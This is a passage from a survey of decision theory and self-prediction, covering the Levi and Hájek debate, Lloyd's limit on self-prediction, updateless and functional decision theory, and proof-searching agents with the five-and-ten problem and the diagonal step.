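His deeper worry is that self-prediction would make rules of rational choice pointless. He argues that a rational agent would have to be certain that she will choose rationally. She would then regard only the best options as possible, so a rule for picking the best options would exclude nothing. Hájek replies that rational people need not be so sure of their own rationality. Even someone who is certain that she will choose the best option may have to deliberate to find out which one it is. If she saw the answer immediately, she would not need to deliberate.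 Hájek quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who made the same point about anyone who already knows all the logical consequences of what they know.

This seems a good answer for agents that need time to think. But Levi's argument applies to an ideal reasoner that has read its own code. Such a reasoner cannot regard the act it rejects as possible, so it has no use for a rule that compares the two acts. The LessWrong discussion describes the same fault in EDT.

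### What remains of the thesis

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a narrower thesis. They compare a deliberating agent to Miss Marple, who was 75% confident until lunch that the butler did it and is now considering new evidence. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and she doesn't yet have a new figure. They argue that such gaps are common, so gaps during deliberation are less of a threat to probability theory than Hájek fears.

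Liu and Price's main argument concerns the agent's point of view. When a landlady asks a guest at breakfast whether he will have toast, he normally answers by deciding whether to have it. If she then asks whether he expects to order toast today, he can only go back to her first question. Liu and Price argue that while he is deciding, "What will I do?" amounts to "What shall I do?", and that he can't answer that with evidence about his breakfast habits.

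They accept that he might remember an earlier forecast, or carry a phone that predicts his order. They say that whether the phone's forecast counts as his own depends on what counts as the agent. This is a large concession if the agent is a program, because one routine can estimate the program's output and the routine that compares its options can read that estimate. A programmer might have good reasons to keep the estimate from the second routine, but a program that lets the routine read it is still making a decision.

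The remaining point is mostly a restriction on how an agent may use its forecast, and the two sides nearly agree on it. The philosopher James Joyce rejects Levi's thesis and describes deliberation as a process of updating beliefs about one's own acts. But in a passage that Liu and Price quote, he also says it is always a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) therefore treats his disagreement with Levi as largely terminological.

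In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova also focuses on the use of self-predictions and objects that Hájek overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis. On her description, this version says that a deliberating agent should not take into account evidence about what she is likely to do, whatever probabilities she may have. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that the usual objections to self-prediction do not support a blanket ban on using it, so even this version may be too strict. In any case, EDT avoids the fallacy that Joyce describes, because it requires only that an act's probability be above zero and does not favor an act for being probable.

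### How fast an agent can predict its own decision

An agent that needs time to think will stay uncertain while it deliberates, unless it can predict its decision faster than it can make it. In *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd 2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd offers a proof that no general method can do this. He considers "deciders", programs that answer yes or no to a problem. Each decider has a number, and a time limit that depends on the lengths of that number and of the problem. If it has not answered by then, its answer counts as no.

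Suppose a predictor could work out any decider's answer to any problem within the time limit that applies to deciders. A programmer could use it to build a contrary decider, *g*. Given any decider's number, *g* runs the predictor to find out what that decider answers when its problem is its own number, then gives the opposite answer. This takes *g* no longer than the limit, if we ignore the short time needed to reverse the answer. When *g* is given its own number, it gives the opposite of the answer predicted for it, so the predictor is wrong. A correct predictor must therefore sometimes take longer than the limit. An extension of Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem shows that if deciders have no time limit, no program can correctly predict all of them, however long it runs.

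This result rules out a method that is always correct and always fast enough, but it allows fast predictions of particular decisions. Suppose a program counts to a million and then returns "smoke" whatever its input. Anyone who reads its code can predict the output without doing the counting, and the program could do the same if it read its own code before counting. Lloyd recalls that at a restaurant in Santa Fe, his wife would know exactly what he was going to order while he was still studying the menu. The limit is on the number of computational steps, so a predictor with a faster computer can finish first. A method that is allowed some mistakes can also be right most of the time.

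Lloyd's summary claims more than his proof shows. He says a time-limited decider takes longer to simulate her decision than to make it, and his questionnaire for free will labels as a liar anyone who can model her own behaviour and also claims to predict her decisions. The proof shows only that a general prediction method must sometimes fail, and the failure it constructs involves a program designed to contradict its predictor. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more careful claim that if an agent is free to choose, its choice cannot *always* be predicted, even with full information and no randomness in how it decides.

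In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) doubt that the speed of a prediction matters to free will. They imagine a computer in a locked safe that simulates a cook and his apartment overnight to work out what he will make for breakfast. If a correct prediction threatens his freedom, they argue, it does so whether the simulation finishes before or after breakfast. They think it matters more whether the simulation had to include something that corresponds to the cook's thoughts. They conjecture, but have not proved, that predicting most programs requires this kind of simulation.

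For an EDT agent, however, timing matters. If the agent chooses before the simulation finishes, it is uncertain while choosing and can compare its options. But if it reads the result first, one of its options has probability zero and the comparison fails. Lloyd's theorem does not rule this out in the smoking lesion, where the program only has to compare two sums and a short proof could establish its output before it acts. Some designs for proof-searching agents protect against this with a rule similar to the contrary decider's: if the agent ever proves that it will not take an action, it takes that action.

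## How updateless decision theory evaluates its own possible outputs

An agent that follows updateless decision theory considers each output its program could return, works out how the world would go if the program returned it, and returns the output with the best result. The agent knows its code from the start, but it does not try to predict its output before choosing it, and does not know the output until it finishes the comparison.

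### Dai's algorithm

In the 2009 version of UDT, the agent's program S contains a list of world programs, P1, P2 and so on, each describing a way the whole world might be. The agent exists in a world if that world's program calls S as a subroutine. S also contains a utility function over the histories of these programs, where a history is a complete record of a program's run. The agent's preferences reduce to a probability for each world program and a utility for each history if its preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in the others.

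When S receives an input X, it does the following:

1. It looks inside the world programs for the places where they call S on X.
2. For each possible output Y, it uses its mathematical intuition to assign probabilities to the histories that the world programs would have if S returned Y on X.
3. It multiplies the utility of each history by its probability and adds up the results.
4. It returns the Y with the highest total.

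McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the total as

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where E is a list of histories, one for each world program, and M is the mathematical intuition. For every X and every Y, the probabilities M(X, Y, E) must add up to 1. This means that the intuition has to supply a full set of probabilities even for outputs that S will never return. EDT's formula had no value for refraining once the agent had proved that it would smoke. UDT has a value there by definition, but neither Dai nor McAllister explains how the intuition finds it.

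S's output can affect world programs that don't call S. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives the example of a world program that calls a different subroutine, S′, which always returns the same output as S. Choosing an output for S then also determines what S′ returns. It would likewise determine the output of a subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's output.

S never uses X to rule out worlds, although it often behaves as if it had. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. After two red balls, an ordinary Bayesian would say 3/8. S considers every order in which the ten balls could come out, but its answer affects only the orders that start with two reds, because only those call S with that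 history. The third ball is red in 3/8 of them, so answering 3/8 gives the best average score. UDT departs from Bayesian updating only where the output affects worlds that the observation would rule out, as in counterfactual mugging.

### The lesion and Newcomb's problem as world programs

Dai writes his examples in the programming language Python. In the same style, the smoking lesion looks like this:

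```
def lesion_world(lesion):
    risk = 0.9 if lesion else 0.1
    utility = -100 * risk
    if S(X) == "smoke":
        utility = utility + 10
    return utility
```

The agent gives a weight of 0.5 to the run with the lesion and 0.5 to the run without it. Both runs call S on the same input, so they get the same output. The totals are

"smoke": 0.5 × (−80) + 0.5 × 0 = −40

"refrain": 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−10) = −50

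and S returns "smoke". These are the figures that CDT gave, but UDT gets them without deleting any causal arrow. The two weights belong to the runs of the world program, and nothing that S returns can change them.

The calculation doesn't use the statistics about other smokers. A programmer could add the thousand people in the table to the world program, but if their behaviour doesn't depend on S, they would add the same amount to both totals. The program assumes that the lesion doesn't change S or X. Egan's lesion affects people's behaviour, so a faithful translation may have to let it change the agent's code or its input, which makes the problem harder.

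In Newcomb's problem the predictor also calls S:

```
def newcomb_world():
    prediction = S(X)
    opaque_box = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
    if S(X) == "one box":
        return opaque_box
    return opaque_box + 1000
```

The first call happens when the predictor fills the boxes, and the second when the agent chooses. Since S returns the same output on the same input, the two calls always agree. One-boxing therefore scores 1,000,000 and two-boxing scores 1,000. No output leads to the history in which the agent collects $1,001,000.

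This answers the earlier worry that an agent who reads its own code will take both boxes. A UDT agent accepts that its code has already settled what is in the opaque box, but the code has settled the agent's choice in the same way. When the agent supposes that S returns "two boxes", it has to suppose this about both calls to S.

The two problems differ in the line of each program that sets the large stake. The contents of the opaque box depend on S(X), while the risk of cancer depends only on the lesion. UDT would advise Susan differently if the lesion also depended on S(X). Suppose a geneticist runs S before Susan is born and implants the lesion only if S returns "smoke". Susan then faces a version of Newcomb's problem, although the lesion is as harmful as before. Smoking scores 10 − 90 = −80 and refraining scores −10, so UDT refrains.

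One participant in a LessWrong discussion objected that such results may depend on how the programmer writes the world program. In Newcomb's problem, the programmer could have written `prediction = S1(X)`, where S1 is a fixed copy of the agent's code. For the output that S actually returns, this program gives the same payoff as the original. But if one supposes that S returns something else while S1 stays the same, two-boxing always yields a thousand dollars more. Another participant replied that two programs that give different payoffs for any possible output describe different problems, so the original description must have been incomplete. The critic answered that a decision theory is supposed to determine what would follow from each output, since one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about this.

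The critic seems to be right. Dai's remarks about S′ imply that the output of S1 should change along with that of S, but this requires the mathematical intuition to identify them as the same program. Writing "S" in both places makes that identification in advance.

### What the intuition's probabilities mean

Dai's formula does not specify how to interpret "if S returned Y". It could be an ordinary conditional probability, which an agent can calculate while it is still unsure what S returns. Or it could be a logical counterfactual, which supposes that S returned something other than what it actually returns.

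Dai seems to favour the first reading. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the 2009 version as EDT's formula without the observations. It also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who recalls that Dai hopes to get the right suppositions by conditioning a probability distribution that is uncertain about logic. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) acknowledge this intention but prefer the second reading, partly because UDT seems to disagree with an updateless form of EDT about the smoking lesion.

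Whether the two readings differ in Susan's case depends on what the agent knows about itself. An agent that has read S and X learns nothing about the lesion from supposing that S returns "smoke", so conditioning gives −40 and −50, the same as the counterfactual. If the agent instead can't understand its own code and treats itself as one more person from the table, conditioning gives EDT's original totals of −64 and −26, and the agent refrains. McAllister's definition also allows this intuition, because the intuition's probabilities add up to 1. On the counterfactual reading, the lesion keeps its probability of 0.5, because returning a different output would not have given anyone a lesion.

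Conditioning can also go wrong for an agent that understands its code well. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine a rational agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 with everything else the same, she would have been poorer. A program that knows it maximises expected utility could similarly infer, from the supposition that S returns "refrain", that its calculation had favoured refraining, and so that refraining has some advantage it has not yet noticed.

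Once the agent has worked out what S returns, conditioning on any other output is undefined, as it was for EDT. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, warn that a version of UDT that conditions on its own output could have the same problem. The counterfactual reading can still be used when the agent is certain of its output, but only if someone can say what it means. A program that returned a different output would violate the laws of logic. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws it would violate and how this would affect other mathematical statements, but they are not sure that these questions have answers.

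Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic. They point out that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though it may well be a theorem. This is good evidence that people can reason about mathematical statements they haven't settled, but weaker evidence that an agent can work out what would follow if a statement it has already settled as true were false.

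Yudkowsky and Soares reject the proposal to ask instead what would happen if the agent used a different decision procedure. Newcomb's predictor has studied the procedure that the agent really uses, so the agent would still have to imagine that this procedure behaved differently.

### Choosing a whole policy

The 2009 algorithm, now called UDT 1.0, chooses an output only for the input it has received. *UDT1.01*, a later series on the theory, quotes a 2010 post in which Dai says he had assumed that choosing each output well would also produce the best overall strategy, because UDT accounts for the logical connections between its instances. He then found an apparent counterexample.

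In this example, someone copies the agent, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. If they choose different letters, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing. Copy 1 might expect copy 2 to choose the same letter it does, because both run the same program on very similar problems, and then each letter is worth $0. Or it might treat copy 2's choice as a coin toss, which makes each letter worth $5. The letters tie in both cases, and if both copies break ties in favour of A, they get nothing.

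Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, compares policies, which are complete mappings from possible inputs to actions. Of the four policies here, the two that give both copies the same letter earn nothing, and the two that give them different letters earn $10 for each copy. McAllister's formula for UDT 1.1 replaces M(X, Y, E) with M(f, E), where f is a policy, so the comparison doesn't depend on the input. Both copies do the same calculation and choose the same policy, for example "A if my number is 1, B if it is 2". Each copy then outputs the letter that the policy assigns to its number.

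The LessWrong page gives another example, in which the agent's expectations about itself lead it to a worse outcome. The agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to having chosen $10 in that case, and suppose it treats that choice as independent of the present one. Choosing $10 is then worth 10*p* and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − *p*), so a UDT 1.0 agent takes the $10 if *p* is more than 2/3. If *p* is that high whichever way the coin lands, the agent takes the $10 both times, and its expectation is correct. UDT 1.1 compares "always $10" with "always $20" and takes the $20.

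The two versions differ less sharply than these examples suggest, because nobody has specified what the mathematical intuition must be like. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a UDT 1.0 agent can solve the problem of the two copies if its intuition happens to predict A from copy 1 and B from copy 2. Another replied that this only builds the known answer into the intuition. UDT 1.1 doesn't need such luck, which is a good reason to prefer it. In the lesion program, S receives only one input, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an output, and the two versions agree.

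### Intervening on the algorithm's output

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, and the functional decision theory (FDT) that he and Soares later developed, replace the mathematical intuition with a graph. Some of the graph's nodes stand for physical events and others for mathematical facts. One node stands for what the agent's own decision procedure returns on its present input. To evaluate an act, the agent sets that node to the act and recalculates everything that depends on it. CDT does the same with the node for the physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule with the operator *do*, the standard notation for an outside intervention:

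FDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E[U | do(output of my decision procedure = *a*)]

The agent needs a node for its output in order to apply this rule, but it does not need to know the output's value.

In Newcomb's problem, the output node has arrows to both the act and the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. In the smoking lesion, the output node has an arrow to the act but not to the cancer, so an FDT agent smokes.

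EDT and CDT, by contrast, can use the same model for both problems, changing only the labels. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot consistently both take one box and smoke.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this combination with a test that even a CDT agent can apply. Before the predictor makes its prediction, the agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box, because that makes a full box more likely. She would turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, even before the cancer develops, because it would do nothing for her health. A two-boxer can reply that this shows only that binding oneself in advance is useful, but the test still shows that the two problems differ by CDT's own standards.

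In the detailed version of their lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares let the lesion determine which of two utility functions the agent has, one that values smoking at $1,000 and one that values it at −$1. Each utility function goes with its own decision procedure, and the agent cannot tell which of the two she is running. Surviving is worth $1,000,000. Without the lesion the chance of survival is 99%, and with it the chance is 1%. Let *p* be her probability for the lesion, and *q* her probability that the other procedure would return "smoke". If she does have the lesion, her calculation is

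smoking: *p*(10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − *p*)(990,000 + 1,000*q*)

refraining: *p* × 10,000 + (1 − *p*)(990,000 + 1,000*q*)

Smoking scores higher by 1,000*p*. Her output affects what she does only if she has the lesion, because otherwise the other procedure controls her action. In the running example, the weight on the lesion is 0.5, so this would cut the advantage of smoking from 10 units to 5.

After this calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They accept the complaints about its statistics and the agent's ignorance of her own desires, and grant that EDT can handle the problem with a tickle defence. So the problem gives little reason to prefer FDT to EDT, even though FDT gets the answer without appealing to self-knowledge.

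FDT's answer also depends on having the right graph. Someone has to decide that no arrow leads from the output to the cancer, just as someone decided to leave S out of the line for risk in the lesion program. Researchers have methods for inferring causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of none for logical arrows, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Part of the difficulty, according to Soares and Fallenstein, is that the graph must connect the agent to every copy of its algorithm, even one written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It must also handle partial copies, such as an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise.

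Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT, which would condition on the output instead of intervening on it. They don't adopt it, because nobody has a formal definition of probabilities conditional on false logical statements. Instead, they ask for the graph as an input. Dai's formula left open whether to condition on the output or use a counterfactual, and FDT uses the counterfactual.

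### Classifying the theories

MacDermott and colleagues compare these theories by adding a node for the agent's decision rule, which determines its act for every possible observation. They classify each theory by two features. The first is whether it evaluates acts given what the agent has observed or evaluates whole rules without using the observations. The second is whether it represents a hypothetical choice by ordinary conditioning, by a physical intervention as in CDT, or by a logical intervention that changes every instance of the agent's algorithm.

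The resulting six theories are applied to Newcomb's problem, a transparent version of it, and the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts the million in one of them if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent plays against an opponent with the same source code. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

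| Theory | What it evaluates | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Acts, by conditioning | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Acts, by physical intervention | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Acts, by logical intervention | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Rules, by conditioning | One box | One box | Cooperate |
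| Updateless CDT | Rules, by physical intervention | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Rules, by logical intervention | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes isolates the effect of ignoring observations. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that always takes both boxes can expect $11,000, while one that leaves the $1,000 behind whenever it sees the million can expect $990,010. The twin prisoner's dilemma isolates the effect of a logical intervention. Updateless CDT defects because it considers a physical change to the agent's own rule, which leaves the twin's rule as it was, while FDT cooperates because it considers a logical change, which affects both players.

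The rule Yudkowsky and Soares write down for functional decision theory (FDT) chooses an act for the present observation, as UDT 1.0 does, although they prefer a version that chooses policies. MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as choosing a whole policy, which makes it a counterpart of UDT 1.1.

They think updateless EDT differs from FDT only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion (which isn't in their table), so it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT also needs only observed correlations, whereas FDT needs the effects of logical interventions, and no one can yet say, even in principle, how to discover those.

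The case for this substitution is stronger for an agent that has read its own code. Once the agent knows its code, its output gives it no further evidence about whether it has the lesion, so updateless EDT smokes in the smoking lesion problem, as FDT does, but without needing a graph. Both theories still need a way to work out what follows from an output that the agent won't return. Dai's framework treats the world as a program, so one proposal is for the agent to search for formal proofs of what follows from each output.

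## Agents that search for proofs about their own action

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev turned this proposal into a definite algorithm in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The world is a program that calls the agent at some point and returns a utility. The agent is also a program, and it can read the source code of both. Write A() for the action that the agent returns and U() for the utility that the world returns. The agent searches for formal proofs, up to a fixed maximum length, of sentences of the form

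A() = a → U() = u

which means "if the agent returns *a*, the world returns *u*". When the search ends, the agent picks the sentence with the highest *u* and returns the action in it.

The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also describe how programs run. Dai left his "mathematical intuition" unspecified, but a programmer could write this proof search today, although it would be far too slow to be practical.

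### The lesion as a proof search

The lesion program had two runs, one with the lesion and one without, each with a weight of 0.5. Slepnev's agent expects a single number, so the program has to average them:

```
def U():
    utility = 0.5 * (-90) + 0.5 * (-10)
    if A() == "smoke":
        utility = utility + 10
    return utility
```

A short proof shows that smoking yields −40, and another shows that refraining yields −50. Both follow from the text of U alone, whatever the code of A. The agent finds both proofs and smokes. Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem, where equally short proofs show that one-boxing yields a million dollars and two-boxing yields a thousand.

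In classical logic, an implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. Because the agent smokes, the sentence "if the agent refrains, the world returns 1,000,000" is true. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such suppositions "counterpossibles" because their premises are logically impossible. An agent using this method could, it seems, find a proof of that sentence and refrain in order to get the 1,000,000.

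Slepnev answers that acting on such a proof would make the proved statement false. If a million were the highest utility in any proof the agent found, the agent would refrain. Refraining yields −50, so the premise would be true and the conclusion false, and PA would have proved a falsehood. As long as PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent gets the highest utility in any proof it finds.

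This argument applies only to the sentence about the action the agent chooses. Suppose the agent finds that one action yields 5 and another yields 1,000. Choosing the second action makes the sentence about it true. But a commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out that nothing shows the first action would have yielded 5.

The method helps with the earlier objection, in which the world program for Newcomb's problem makes the prediction by calling a fixed copy of the agent. Slepnev's agent does not need the world program to label the copy. If the agent can prove that the copy returns the same output as A(), it can also prove that one-boxing yields a million.

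### The five-and-ten problem

The maximum proof length is a weak point. Slepnev later called it a "magic constant", because nothing in the world program determines what it should be. An agent with no limit would need some other rule for stopping, such as stopping once it has one proof for each action. The five-and-ten problem shows what can go wrong with that rule. The agent can take $5 or $10, and it receives whatever it takes:

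```
def U():
    if A() == 5:
        return 5
    if A() == 10:
        return 10
```

If the first proofs the agent finds are of "A() = 5 → U() = 5" and "A() = 10 → U() = 0", it compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. A() = 10 is then false, so the second implication is true, and PA has not proved anything false. The proof of this implication is a spurious proof, since the implication holds only because the agent does not take the $10.

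So far this shows only that the bad outcome is consistent. Löb's theorem shows that it can also be unavoidable. The theorem says that if PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA can prove P itself. PA can therefore prove this conditional only for sentences that it proves anyway, even though the conditional holds for every sentence P, since everything that PA proves is true.

For an agent that acts on proofs, this is dangerous. If a proof that the agent will take $5 would lead it to take $5, and PA can verify this, then such a proof exists. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives the derivation:

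1. Suppose PA proves A() = 5.
2. Then PA proves that A() is not 10, and therefore also that A() = 10 → U() = 0.
3. The agent finds this proof, along with the proof of A() = 5 → U() = 5.
4. It compares 0 with 5 and takes the $5.

PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if A() = 5 is provable, then A() = 5". By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() = 5. PA is sound, so the agent takes the $5.

Step 3 requires that the proof about $10 exists and that PA can prove the agent will find it before any proof that connects $10 with a different utility. The second requirement depends on facts about the order of the agent's search. PA can't always prove such facts, because otherwise the same argument would also prove A() = 10. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this particular kind of self-knowledge is dangerous.

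Slepnev's original agent is safer here. It keeps searching up to its limit, then takes the action with the highest utility it has found. A spurious proof that $10 yields 0 therefore does no harm if the agent also finds the genuine proof that $10 yields 10. The spurious proof can still mislead the agent if the genuine one is too long for it to reach.

### A valid proof from a bad source

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) gives a precise example of a general problem that Benja Fallenstein first raised. In the example, action 1 yields 5, and anything else yields 10. The agent receives a proof from another program and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works on the problem by itself.

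The program that supplies the proof, Q, goes through all possible proofs in search of one for this sentence, X:

"If the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5."

PA proves X, even though the second half looks wrong because other actions yield 10. Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof and passes it to the agent, which checks it and takes action 1. The first half of X is then true because action 1 yields 5, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So if X is provable, X is true. PA can verify this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

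This counts against the idea that Dai's mathematical intuition needs only to be truthful, because a module whose arguments are all valid can still lead the agent to the wrong action. The proof searchers in Slepnev's earlier posts were well behaved by construction, but he worries that a programmer could accidentally write a bad one. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it returns the 10. A genuine proof about the better action has to follow the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it because it doesn't depend on the result. If the agent starts with the actions that seem likely to have short proofs, it may find the spurious proof first. If the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might choose the right action for the same bad reason.

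### What the search order determines

Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly when an agent that knows its search order goes wrong. To set aside questions of time, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops, and so whether a given proof search would ever succeed. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible utilities in a fixed order and stores the first one that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest stored utility. If two actions tie, it takes the one with the higher number in its list of actions.

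For each action, the agent stores either the true utility or the first utility on the list. PA can prove the true one, so the agent stores it unless it stops earlier. If it stops earlier, PA proves two different utilities for the same action, and therefore proves that the agent does not take that action. PA then proves every sentence of the form "if the agent takes this action, then ...", including the one with the first utility on the list, so the agent must have stopped at that utility.

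In the five-and-ten problem, if $10 wins ties, the agent takes $5 exactly when the first utility it tries for $10 is below both 5 and the first utility it tries for $5. Suppose it tries 0 first for $10 and 5 first for $5. If PA proved that the agent does not take $10, the agent would store 0 for $10. It would store 5 for $5, since 5 is both the first utility it tries and the true one, so it would not take $10. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent does not take $10.

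But if the agent tries utility 10 first for taking $10, the only utility it can store for that action is 10, and it takes the $10. With 0, 5 and 10 as the possible utilities, there are nine combinations of first utilities for the two actions, and the agent takes $5 in only two of them.

The general theorem covers any finite number of actions. Benson-Tilsen defines one action as dominating another if its true utility and its first-tried utility are both higher than the other's first-tried utility. An action is safe if it dominates every action with higher true utility and no action with lower true utility dominates it. There is always exactly one safe action, and the agent takes it. The proof uses Löb's theorem as in the example. If the agent took an unsafe action, PA could prove that it didn't, so PA would be unsound.

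An outsider can therefore predict what the agent will do from two numbers for each action, without running any proof search, and the rest of the order does not affect the prediction.

### The diagonal step

Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these models with Slepnev, found a repair in 2011. His first statement of it was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Slepnev built it into an agent with an oracle in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent does the following:

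1. If PA proves that A() is not *a*, for some action *a*, it returns *a* at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action *a*, it finds a utility *u* such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such proof, it gives up.
3. It returns the action with the highest utility from step 2.

The first item is the diagonal step, which people on LessWrong usually call "playing chicken with the universe". It works like the contrary decider in Lloyd's theorem. If PA ever proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore never proves this, so the agent never acts on this step. PA also does not prove in advance that the agent *will* take a given action, because that would imply that the agent does not take the others.

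The diagonal step solves the lesion problem. PA proves that smoking yields −40 and refraining −50. Suppose it also proved that smoking yields −1,000. Smoking can't yield both −40 and −1,000, so PA would prove that the agent does not smoke. The diagonal step would then make the agent smoke, and PA would be unsound. So −40 is the only utility that PA proves for smoking, and by the same argument −50 is the only one for refraining, so the agent smokes.

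The last paragraph's prediction of the agent's action is consistent with the purpose of the step, because it assumes that PA is sound, and PA cannot prove its own soundness. Someone who trusts PA can therefore work out that the agent smokes, but the agent cannot, because it uses only what PA proves. Slepnev uses this to define optimality: if PA proves that some action is best, the agent takes it.

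The oracle makes this version impossible to build, but Nesov (2012) describes one without an oracle in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*. PA can prove the output of any ordinary program that halts, at least by tracing the whole run step by step. The diagonal step therefore can't make the agent's output unprovable, but it only has to keep the agent from finding the proof before it decides.

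To set this up, the programmer needs to know the length *L* within which PA can prove the honest sentences, here those with −40 and −50. The agent lists proofs in order of length, so it will have found both by the time it has listed every proof up to length *L*. Before deciding, the agent runs the proof search for some number of steps, and if it finds a proof about its own action, it does the opposite.

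The number of steps must also be large enough to rule out spurious proofs. If a proof no longer than *L* connected smoking with −1,000, combining it with the genuine proof would give a proof, slightly longer than 2*L*, that the agent doesn't smoke. Nesov therefore makes the diagonal step cover all proofs up to that length. A spurious proof short enough to mislead the agent would then also trigger the diagonal step, which can't happen if PA is sound.

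This gives the same guarantee as the oracle version, provided that somebody knows *L*. A commenter objected that the number of steps is part of the agent's code, so raising it might lengthen the proofs about the agent and so increase *L*. Nesov agreed that this could happen and said that the chosen *L* must remain an upper bound after the change. The lesion program avoids this problem because the honest proofs don't refer to the agent's code.

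The diagonal step doesn't stop the agent from proving conditional statements about its action. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agent can't prove that it will cooperate, but it may still be able to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. That conditional is enough to show the agent that cooperating is better. Nesov also considered extending the step to Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the prediction before it chooses.

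### Whether the agent needs to be ignorant

Benson-Tilsen's theorem suggests that the diagonal step, or something equivalent, is hard to avoid. Suppose the agent starts every list with a symbol for a utility higher than any real one. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would store this symbol for that action. It would then take an action with the symbol stored, and the proof linking that action to an impossible utility would be wrong. Searching from the top down therefore has the same effect as the diagonal step, without a separate rule.

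As a corollary, Benson-Tilsen claims that starting every list at the top is the only order that guarantees the best action, whatever the true utilities are. Take the action whose first-tried utility is lowest, and suppose some possible utility is higher. Another action might have that higher utility and would then dominate the first, so the agent would never take the first action, however good it was. This argument works only if the neglected action can have an even higher utility. If the only possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, an agent with two actions is also guaranteed to take the best one if it starts at 10 for one and at 5 for the other, as long as it breaks ties in favor of the second. The corollary holds without this exception when the possible utilities have no maximum.

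Benson-Tilsen isn't happy with the result. An agent with a diagonal step seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the step if it could edit its own code. The step never runs, so an agent that looked only at what each line of its code does would see no loss in deleting it. But without the step, PA might be able to prove things about the agent that lead it to take $5.

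A participant in a LessWrong discussion objected that the rule forbids harmless self-knowledge. He argued that many agents seem able to know what they will do and still do it for good reasons, and that nobody had shown that a well-behaved agent must lack this knowledge. He thought the rule was there to prevent a contradiction, in which the agent proves that it will take one box, then proves that taking both would yield ten billion dollars, and so takes both.

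Nesov replied that this can't happen if the system is consistent. An agent that proves it will take one box does take one box, so whatever it proves about two-boxing must favor one-boxing, for example that two-boxing would cost it $300. Spurious reasoning can't change the action, but it can determine the action in a stupid way. On his view, an agent can know its decision without harm, as long as it doesn't use this knowledge to construct the decision and so stop acting for the sake of the consequences. The diagonal step makes it easier to prove that the agent hasn't done this.

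This seems right, and it is close to Joyce's point that one should never do something because one is likely to do it. But accepting it also means accepting much of the objection, since the diagonal step removes all advance knowledge of the action to prevent one bad use of it. A more selective rule would be better if anyone could state one.

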